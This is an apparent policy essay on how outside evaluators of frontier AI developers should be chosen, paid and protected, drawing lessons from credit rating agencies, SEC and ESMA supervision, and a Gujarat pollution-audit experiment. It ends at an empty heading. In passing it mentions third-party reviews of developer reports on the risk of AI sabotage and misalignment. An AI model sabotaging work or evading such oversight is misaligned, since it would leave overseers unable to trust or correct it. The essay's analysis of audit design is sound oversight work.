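In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, the leaders of several AI companies called for more outside testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether companies kept their safety commitments. OpenAI backed a bill in the US House that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wanted companies to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rival companies would have the skills to do this, but they are also the testers a developer would least want to see its trade secrets.

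A few days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories welcomed the companies' statements and set out five conditions for making such work credible:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
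- **Several points of view.** Each company embeds more than one organization and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for specified reasons and within a limited time.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't use lawsuits to punish unflattering findings, and the funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that such findings won't cost them their money.
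- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk staff see, with exceptions for customers' data, and can talk to relevant employees one to one.

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October met some of these conditions. It gave METR's team access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic said METR would publish its results and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

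The Forum's letter, which came three weeks before the OpenAI dispute, protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. An evaluator's right to candid conversations with employees is of little use if those employees could lose their jobs for speaking. A company could reduce that risk by stating in writing who may speak to the evaluator, about which subjects, and whom to ask when unsure.

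### Terms that protect both the secrets and the report

The most important term is who may redact a report, and for what reasons. In November, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's assessment. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. That is an improvement, but it might still have allowed most of the November redactions, because information that could speed up rival developers might well count as both intellectual property and a matter of public safety.

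A list of permitted reasons for redaction works better if the developer isn't the only judge of what falls under it. The developer and the assessor could appoint a referee, such as a lawyer with technical advisers, to read the full text and settle disputes. They could also agree that the developer may redact the evidence for a conclusion but never the conclusion itself, and that each redaction expires after a set time unless the developer can justify keeping it. AI methods go out of date quickly, so a measurement that would help a rival today may be harmless to publish in a year or two.

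The contract should also let the evaluator mark every omission. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 20, and developers block 15 of those 20 reports. The public would see 85 reports, five of which describe serious problems, and would think the rate was about 6% when it was actually 20%. If each blocked report left a visible gap, readers would at least know that 15 were missing. The same thing can happen within a single report if a developer can delete paragraphs without readers knowing.

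A report should mark planned checks that were dropped as well as text that was redacted. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, but it disclosed the change. Otherwise, readers would not have known that the check had been planned.

Someone should also review whether the omissions are justified. METR has only sometimes done this. For a review published in March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tried to show where its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

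An evaluator also needs the right to publish its disagreement. METR (2026) did so in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

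Permission to publish can be less secure than a right to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They had started the review under older terms and expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto may make a writer more careful, and readers cannot measure that effect.

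An evaluator with a right to speak to a regulator could show it the full evidence and ask whether the redactions were fair. Publishing that evidence would reveal trade secrets to competitors, but a regulator can read them without passing them on. Huang and Wang recommend something similar in finance, where rating agencies could share anonymized data with regulators looking for fraud. The Forum's letter asks for access to company boards and "other privileged oversight bodies", but doesn't say whether these include regulators. A board is a weaker safeguard, because its members may also want to keep bad news quiet.

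This right has drawbacks, because governments also leak secrets and employees may speak less freely if they think a regulator will hear what they say. The contract could let the evaluator report only serious risks, suspected violations of the law and disputes over redactions. The regulator would also need some power to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior on their own, and that someone must require companies to fix the problems testers find.

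Continued access for an evaluator that reports honestly is the hardest thing to guarantee. METR took no money from Anthropic, yet it acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment matters for other reasons, but it doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because a blunt evaluator can still lose access, just as a blunt rating agency can lose an arranger's next deal.

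A contract can reduce this pressure by running for a fixed period, such as two years, and by requiring the developer to give reasons if it ends the work early. The evaluator should be free to publish those reasons and its own response. But the contract can't make the developer renew, and it can't stop other developers from choosing a more lenient evaluator after reading a critical report.

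## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

An assessor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. A client that can choose among several verdicts can get a flattering one even if every assessor is honest. Credit ratings suffered from both problems, and AI audits could too. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), whose firm sells such audits and might gain from stricter standards, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

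### Wanting the fee and choosing the verdict

A rating agency that wants a client's next fee may be lenient even if the client has consulted nobody else, because the client can go elsewhere next time. Rating shopping is a different problem, in which a client seeks several opinions and uses only the most favorable.

Before 2008, arrangers of mortgage securities shopped for ratings by showing a pool of loans to several agencies, getting free preliminary opinions, and hiring the agency that gave the most favorable one. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, described the practice this way in 2008, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023).

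Shopping also makes the desire for fees more dangerous, because an agency that knows its client is comparing offers will be tempted to match the best one. Lucas recalls that Fitch, trying to win structured business after 1989, would match whichever of Moody's and S&P was more generous. He worked at Moody's then, so he is talking about a competitor, but the CDO adjustments that *Rating Shopping or Catering?* describes fit the same pattern.

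If a neutral fund pays every AI evaluator but the developer decides which report to publish, the developer can still shop for a favorable one. Requiring the developer to publish every report would address that, but if it still hires the evaluators, they have a reason to please it because they want its next contract.

### How honest assessors produce inflated verdicts

Suppose each assessor's score equals a model's true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve, average zero and are independent of one another, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is σ. No assessor is biased. The developer asks two of them and publishes the higher score. If their errors are X and Y, the published error is

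max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the average size of a bell-curve error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The second term therefore averages

½ × √2σ × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

More assessors make it worse. The last column of the table takes a model whose true quality is one σ below the pass mark.

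| Assessors consulted | Average error in the best score | Chance that at least one passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ too high | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85σ too high | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16σ too high | 58% |

Shopping does harm by letting the developer hide scores. If the developer gets two scores and has to publish both, readers can average them. The average is unbiased and its typical error is only 0.71σ, so the second score makes the public better informed.

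Assessors who use similar methods will make similar errors, so a developer gains less by shopping between them. If the correlation between two assessors' errors is ρ, the inflation shrinks to 0.56σ × √(1 − ρ), or about 0.40σ when ρ is 0.5. But a second opinion from an assessor with the same blind spots is also less useful.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models the ratings market around this selection effect. The agencies in the model are unbiased. When a bond is simple, they nearly agree, and shopping gains the issuer little. When it is complex, their ratings differ enough to make shopping worthwhile, and adding more agencies makes the bias from shopping worse. The effect depends on buyers failing to allow for it, since a buyer who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract 0.85σ from the rating.

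Frontier models are so complex that honest assessors can disagree widely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, had a very wide range. A developer that could collect several estimates this uncertain and publish only one could choose the most favorable.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that are willing to inflate ratings but risk their reputations if they get caught. Some buyers in the model take ratings at face value. The agencies inflate more when there are many such buyers, and during booms, when inflating puts less of their reputation at risk. Competition between agencies can make the outcome worse because it makes it easier for issuers to shop for a favorable rating. As a remedy, the paper suggests having issuers pay before they learn the rating and making every completed rating public.

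Cuomo's 2008 agreement with the three big agencies adopted only the fees. Arrangers had to pay an agency for its preliminary review of a mortgage security even if they didn't then hire it. The fees were meant to let strict agencies survive, but according to Lucas, arrangers don't commission reviews from agencies they know to be strict.

An AI developer could also shop for a pass from a single evaluator by asking for repeated tests. If the errors in each test were independent, a model one standard deviation of test error below the pass mark would pass after about six tries on average, without any improvement. A public register that lists each assessment before it starts would expose the repeated tests. But a developer could still hire only an evaluator it already knew to be lenient, unless someone else chose the evaluator.

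### When S&P began charging issuers

S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors to charging issuers is the closest thing to a historical experiment on how the choice of payer affects ratings. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so for a time both companies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

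Comparing two ratings of the same bond is a good design because a change in the economy should affect both. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. One would expect this pattern if S&P was trying to please its most important clients.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* is more favorable to issuer-pay. It finds that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because issuers began showing it good news it hadn't seen before.

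The pattern in the fees makes me-too leniency more plausible, but private information may also be most useful for weaker companies, so both could have contributed. The 1974 switch is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but much weaker evidence that it made them worse.

### More rivals and more side business

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch issued roughly a tenth of corporate ratings in the late 1990s and about a third by 2007, but its share varied between industries. Where Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

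But Fitch's growth wasn't random, and Fitch may have grown most in industries that were changing in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition lowered the quality of corporate ratings is therefore disputed.

Lucas reports that the Wall Street Journal analyzed about 30,000 ratings on $3 trillion of debt in 2019. In most kinds of structured debt, the newer agencies DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar were more likely than the big three to give the same bond a higher grade. A newcomer with no track record has little to offer an issuer besides a higher grade. The comparison can't show whose grades were right, but it does show that issuers could gain by shopping around for ratings.

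The clearest evidence that a client's money buys leniency comes from India. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses data on which companies bought other services from their rating agencies and how much they paid. Agencies that sold these services to a company rated it higher than other agencies did. Yet companies that bought the services defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount paid. If the agencies had given higher ratings because they learned good news while doing the extra work, those companies should have defaulted less often.

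This result supports the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with a developer. A large consulting firm such as Accenture will probably find this condition harder to accept than a small nonprofit.

### The case for leaving issuer-pays alone

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a Progressive Policy Institute paper, defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that because issuers pay, anyone can see the ratings for free and criticize them. Most buyers want ratings from more than one agency, which leaves issuers less room to shop for a favorable one. It also says buyers allow for some of the bias, citing a 2019 study in which bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default but also had to pay more interest.

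He also cites evidence on mortgage securities that is consistent with issuers shopping for ratings. Below the AAA grade, losses were much higher on layers with one rating than on layers with several. An issuer that consulted several agencies and hid all but one of their answers would leave buyers with a single published rating.

Mandel's defense of the agencies' record in the financial crisis is less convincing. He shows that among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. But the senior layers of these securities lose money only after the junior ones, so the contracts alone would produce much of that ordering. An agency could rank the securities correctly and still be badly wrong about how safe an AAA bond was.

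The argument from buyers' caution also applies less well to AI. A bond buyer who distrusts a rating can demand more interest, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model carried out had no chance to demand better terms beforehand.

Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest, according to Mandel. Investors benefit from a harsh rating before they buy, because it lowers the price, but afterward they want the agency to be slow to downgrade what they own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes a study in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator paid by a developer's rivals or business customers might similarly favor them.

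Lucas challenges reformers more seriously by looking at what S&P did once it had no new fees to win. Arrangers sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. If fees had been the only problem, S&P should then have corrected its ratings quickly.

In April 2008, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of subprime indexes would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade when UBS made this prediction.

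Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge these bonds. He isn't neutral, since he worked on the UBS forecasts and then spent ten years at Moody's. But the forecasts came true, so it was fair to measure S&P against them. It is less clear that S&P had no motive to delay. Lucas argues that arrangers had given up on subprime and were in no position to boycott S&P elsewhere, but an agency that expects lawsuits may still hesitate to admit how wrong its original grades were.

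Lucas still thinks issuer-pays did harm. In his view, decades of easy fees let S&P make money without being good at credit analysis, and its skills decayed. If he is right, removing the conflict would not bring those skills back right away. He proposes capping what an agency earns from issuers at what it earns from selling research to investors. The ratio of issuer income to research income was about 20 to 1 at the time.

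Regulators' reliance on ratings may have done more harm than issuers' paying for them. The theoretical paper *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that it did, and that the issuer-pays model can work efficiently if someone can force issuers to disclose the results. McGuire, the head of Moody's rating practice, made a related argument to the SEC in 1995. If only investors use ratings, an agency has to stay credible to sell them. Once regulators use them too, the issuer is buying "a license from a government", and investors who want to satisfy those regulators also prefer high ratings. An AI safety certificate that protected a developer from lawsuits would create the same problem, because it would be worth buying even if nobody believed it.

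### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each industrial plant chose an auditor to measure its pollution, negotiated a price and paid the auditor directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years.

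The sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to the new system, according to 3ie, an organization that funds studies of development programs. The others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. UChicago Urban Labs gives the fee as 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
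- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

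Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system and kept misreporting at the others, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

We can't tell from the experiment which part of the new system mattered most, because every treated plant got the whole package. The repeat readings alone might have produced much of the effect. If an auditor falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that an engineer repeated at least one of them would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that either random assignment or central payment works on its own.

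Pollution measurements are also easier to recheck, because a second engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the readings. In AI, a second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests at little cost, but it would struggle to recheck a judgment about whether a company's safety culture is sound.

### Other ways to choose and pay AI assessors

A public body could assign assessors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The US nearly tried this for credit ratings. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to choose which agency rated each new structured security. The final Dodd-Frank Act, that year's overhaul of financial regulation, instead required the SEC to study the idea and adopt the Senate's system unless it found a better one. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 without recommending a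 system, and the SEC never adopted one. In *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, Bush (2022) still favors a refined version of the amendment but sees little sign that the SEC wants it.

Mandel and Lucas both object that an agency with guaranteed work and a fixed fee has no reason to do the work well and might just cut costs. The Gujarat experiment suggests rechecking some of the work and paying more for accuracy. Mandel's other objection is harder to meet. Whoever keeps the list of approved agencies has power over them, and a government might use that power against an agency that downgraded its debt. With AI, officials might want an assessor to pass a model that the military uses, or to fail one from a company they dislike.

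The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. The weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a developer that dislikes its auditors can threaten to leave. The memo argues for private auditors partly because it warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to political influence, but the clearinghouse itself would still be federal.

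A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave. Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing, but they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is so little evidence. Those who pay the levy may still want a say in how it is spent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed industry fund, but industry would help write the rules on who qualifies as an assessor. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would keep industry money out of at least one task, defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. That seems sensible, since a lenient definition would affect every audit.

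Mandatory insurance would give the choice of assessor to an insurer, which loses money when an assessment is wrong. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that the law require developers to insure against harm to others. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay for it in claims, so it would want accurate evaluations and could require safety measures as a condition of coverage. Weil points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

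An insurer's financial interest in accuracy is limited by the most it can be made to pay. If a policy covers $10 billion and a disaster costs $1 trillion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he would keep public oversight for those risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers also often can't tell which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

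Philanthropy already supports much of the field. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has raised $7.5 million. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists funders including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. None of them is a developer paying for a verdict on its own model, but they have other interests. An AI insurer gains if audits become routine, and employees may own shares in the companies under review. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may also prefer evaluators who find alarming results. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Even when donors pay, the developer still decides which nonprofit gets access.

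The last option, which Clark and Hadfield favor, is to license several assessors and let them compete for developers' business. Recent proposals call such an assessor an independent verification organization (IVO). Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competition could reward assessors that invent better tests, but if developers choose their own assessors, it could also reward the most lenient. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

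Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) expect the government to revoke the licenses of lenient assessors. Weil replies that this requires a regulator expert enough to check the assessors' judgments, and IVOs were supposed to make such a regulator unnecessary. Even Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory verification it wants for catastrophic risks.

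Competition among assessors is safer when whoever chooses them benefits from accuracy. An insurer or a public body could choose among rival assessors and drop those whose work failed a recheck. Assessors would still have a reason to improve, but developers couldn't reward them for leniency.

### When there are only about six clients

If three AI assessors split six equal clients evenly, each would lose half its revenue if one of its two clients left. Fees from developers are therefore about as dangerous as the fees rating agencies received from the few powerful arrangers in the mortgage business before 2008.

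A voluntary fund has the same weakness. If one of six equal contributors leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its budget, so even a well-meaning manager might avoid assigning strict auditors to contributors.

Random assignment also works less well for AI models because, as Brundage and colleagues note, evaluators specialize. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks. Some jobs may have only one qualified evaluator, which would make a lottery pointless. The same few people would also keep dealing with each other, and an evaluator might go easy on a company where they hoped to work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

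Insurance suffers most from the small number of developers, because claims would be too rare to show quickly whether premiums are right. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance each year of causing an insured loss of $10 billion. A fair premium would be $100 million per developer, but a claim would come only about once every 17 years on average. An insurer that charged half the fair premium could look profitable for a decade or more, while a car insurer with millions of customers would discover such a mistake quickly. Weil suggests making every developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. With only six developers, each share would be large enough to make them care how carefully their rivals behave.

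Other remedies are easier when there are few clients. Journalists and researchers could track every assessment at six companies, so a public register would be simple to run and hard to evade. A public body could also assign two assessors to each developer and publish both verdicts, so that any disagreement would be informative. That would take 12 audits a year and cost about $12 million or more, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs at least $1 million.

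## Did regulating the rating agencies make ratings better?

The reforms changed how rating agencies operate, but nobody has shown that they made ratings more accurate. Agencies that want the NRSRO label must now register with the SEC, be inspected every year and keep their salespeople away from their analysts, but US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings. The best-known study of the 2010 reforms found that corporate bond ratings became less informative afterward.

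### Why a wrong rating can still be worth buying

US regulators began using ratings around 1930, when Federal Reserve banks started to judge member banks' bond holdings by their ratings. According to *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* (Bradshaw, 2020), the 1936 rule against speculative bonds excluded about 45% of the bonds on the New York Stock Exchange. By June 2005, at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal rules and 100 state laws referred to ratings.

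Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argues that these rules turned a rating into a "regulatory license." Suppose an insurer wants to buy a $100 million loan, and its regulator requires $1 million of capital if the loan is investment grade and $10 million if it isn't. If each dollar of capital costs the insurer 10 cents a year, an investment-grade rating saves it $900,000 a year. The insurer would pay well for that rating even if it thought the agency's analysis was worthless.

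*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how regulation that relies on ratings affects their quality. In the model, an agency decides how much to spend on investigating issuers, and regulation rewards investors for holding highly rated bonds. A modest reward can make ratings more or less informative, but if the reward is large enough, the agency stops investigating and sells high grades.

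There is some historical evidence that regulation inflated ratings. In *Did Governmental Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (2018), Behr, Kisgen and Taillard compared companies that Moody's rated before the SEC created the NRSRO label in 1975 with companies that got the same rating afterward. The later group defaulted more often. Moody's had already started charging issuers in 1970, so that change can't easily explain the difference.

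While ratings gained legal force, the agencies had almost no supervision. The SEC never defined an NRSRO or said how to become one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and it added only four agencies to the original three between 1975 and 2000.

### Registration and yearly inspections

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 created a formal registration process. An applicant must disclose its methods and have enough money and managers to do the work properly. It must also supply statements from large investors who have used its ratings for at least three years. This helps keep out bogus agencies, but a newcomer has to find customers before it can get the registration many customers want.

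The SEC registered the first agencies under the Act in 2007, the year the mortgage downgrades began. The Act therefore came too late to prevent the bad ratings, and the crisis wasn't a fair test of it.

The Act also bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In a staff report, the SEC (2025) explains that its examiners don't assess the quality of an agency's models, and that registration is not a "seal of approval". With these powers, an examiner in 2006 could have criticized an agency for enlarging AAA layers without recording why, but not for using a model built on the assumption that house prices would keep rising, even though that assumption probably did more damage. A supervisor of AI evaluators with the same limit could check that they had run their tests as promised, but not whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

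The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and required it to examine every registered agency each year. The examinations cover eight areas, including conflicts of interest, internal controls and whether the agency follows its own methods. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, the staff found apparent breaches of the rules at eight of the ten agencies. They classed three as serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings, or to raise concerns about fraud:

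- An analyst at one of the big three agencies voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and eventually dismissed the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency failed to apply one or more of its methods to a borrower for about five years, although several rating committees reviewed the case.
- A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings.

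Two agencies, one of them large, had not recorded why their rating of a structured security differed materially from their model's result. Such departures had inflated CDO ratings before the crisis. When examiners asked one small agency for the model outputs behind certain ratings, it gave them a newly written summary instead of the original records.

Compliance seems to have improved since the early examinations. According to Carrier Management (2013), SEC staff found that six agencies had not followed their own methods, four smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business, and nine had kept inadequate records of rating actions. The 2024 report describes fewer failures of each kind. But the staff choose files to examine based on risk, and their priorities change from year to year, so the counts are only a rough measure of improvement.

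Examiners respond to most problems with a recommendation, and agencies usually comply. But one small agency still had not fixed a fault that examiners found in 2022, when it didn't appear to gather and analyze all the important facts before issuing a rating.

The SEC can also impose fines. In September 2024 it fined six agencies a total of about $49 million for failing to keep employees' business messages. The fines for Moody's and S&P were $20 million each, about two days of S&P's 2023 ratings revenue. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* page lists the order against Fitch, another of the six.

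The SEC has been toughest on Egan-Jones, the small agency that Huang and Wang compared with S&P. In 2013 the SEC revoked its registration to rate structured securities and government debt, after finding that Egan-Jones had misstated how long it had rated them. In October 2025 Egan-Jones applied to return. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) questioned whether the company had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", partly because of findings from earlier examinations. Egan-Jones defended its resources in a letter, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026), but the SEC turned down the application in August.

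Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to resolve any concerns and that its other registrations were unaffected. It can still rate companies, banks and insurers. A regulator that doubts an assessor may find it much easier to refuse a new license than to revoke one that clients already depend on.

### Keeping clients away from the analysts

SEC rules forbid anyone who helps determine ratings from taking part in sales or being influenced by sales considerations. The rule is reasonable, but analysts can feel commercial pressure without speaking to a salesperson. In 2023, SEC staff found that a small agency's performance measures rewarded analysts for working as fast as possible, whatever the quality. The agency dropped the measures, but the staff still saw weaknesses a year later.

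Another rule limits how much an agency can depend on one client. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. Egan-Jones expected to exceed this limit in 2025 because an insurance company wanted unusually many ratings before the end of the year. The SEC (2026) refused to exempt it, and Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that Egan-Jones publicly objected.

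The SEC had been more flexible with other small agencies. It granted exemptions to Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar in 2011 and 2012, and extended each twice, while they expanded into commercial mortgage securities. Only a few arrangers sold these securities, so a strict limit would have made it hard for new agencies to enter the market, and the SEC put competition first. It later noted that those ratings were public and that several agencies usually rated each deal, while Egan-Jones usually gives its private ratings only to the client.

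If every client had to provide less than 10% of an AI evaluator's revenue, the evaluator would need at least eleven clients, so it couldn't work only for frontier developers. With six developers as clients, it would have to earn more than 40% of its revenue elsewhere.

Analysts may also be lenient toward a company they hope to work for. Dodd-Frank therefore requires a "look-back" review when an analyst leaves to join a client. The agency must check whether the analyst's interest in the job influenced any ratings during the previous year, and revise those it did. Agencies must also report certain job moves to the SEC, which publishes them.

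Findings on such moves are mixed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts of structured securities who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar deals. Analysts may have a reason to be accurate if they hope a bank will hire them for their skill, but a reason to be inaccurate if they hope to work for a company they rate. Someone who moves from an AI evaluator to a developer they have assessed is more like an analyst who joins a company they rated.

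### Removing ratings from the rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge borrowers. White had proposed something similar in 2009. Banks now have to decide for themselves whether a bond counts as investment grade. For structured securities, many use a formula based on the underlying loans and how much loss the lower layers can absorb. The SEC has also removed ratings from most of its rules.

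Section 939A did not affect state insurance regulation, which still relies heavily on ratings, or private contracts that require them. Bradshaw concludes that regulation still relies substantially on ratings despite the law's aims.

Another measure of risk can also be worse than a rating. In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital for home-loan securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses instead. *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) calculated that by 2012 insurers needed less than $4 billion of capital for these securities, down from about $19 billion under the old rules. The new requirements covered expected losses but left little to absorb unexpected ones. The regulators had removed the agencies' conflict of interest, but they had also cut capital requirements sharply, which insurers welcomed.

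### Supervision in Europe

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised rating agencies in the EU since 2011. It can inspect them, fine them and withdraw their registration, but like the SEC it can't interfere with the content of ratings or methods. Its fines have been small. It fined Fitch about €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021, both over conflicts of interest, and S&P €1.1 million in 2023 for releasing ratings too early.

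The EU also introduced rotation, which forces issuers to change agencies after a set time. The European Commission had proposed this for most ratings, but the final 2013 law covered only re-securitizations, which are securities backed by other structured securities. An agency can rate new re-securitizations backed by assets from the same originator for four years, and then must stop for up to four years. Small agencies are exempt.

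Rotation has had no real test, because hardly anyone was issuing re-securitizations in Europe by then and the EU later banned most of them. It might reduce an assessor's incentive to please a client, since the work will end anyway, but the next assessor has to start from scratch. This could be a problem in AI, where understanding a developer's systems takes months and few evaluators could take over.

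### Liability for bad ratings

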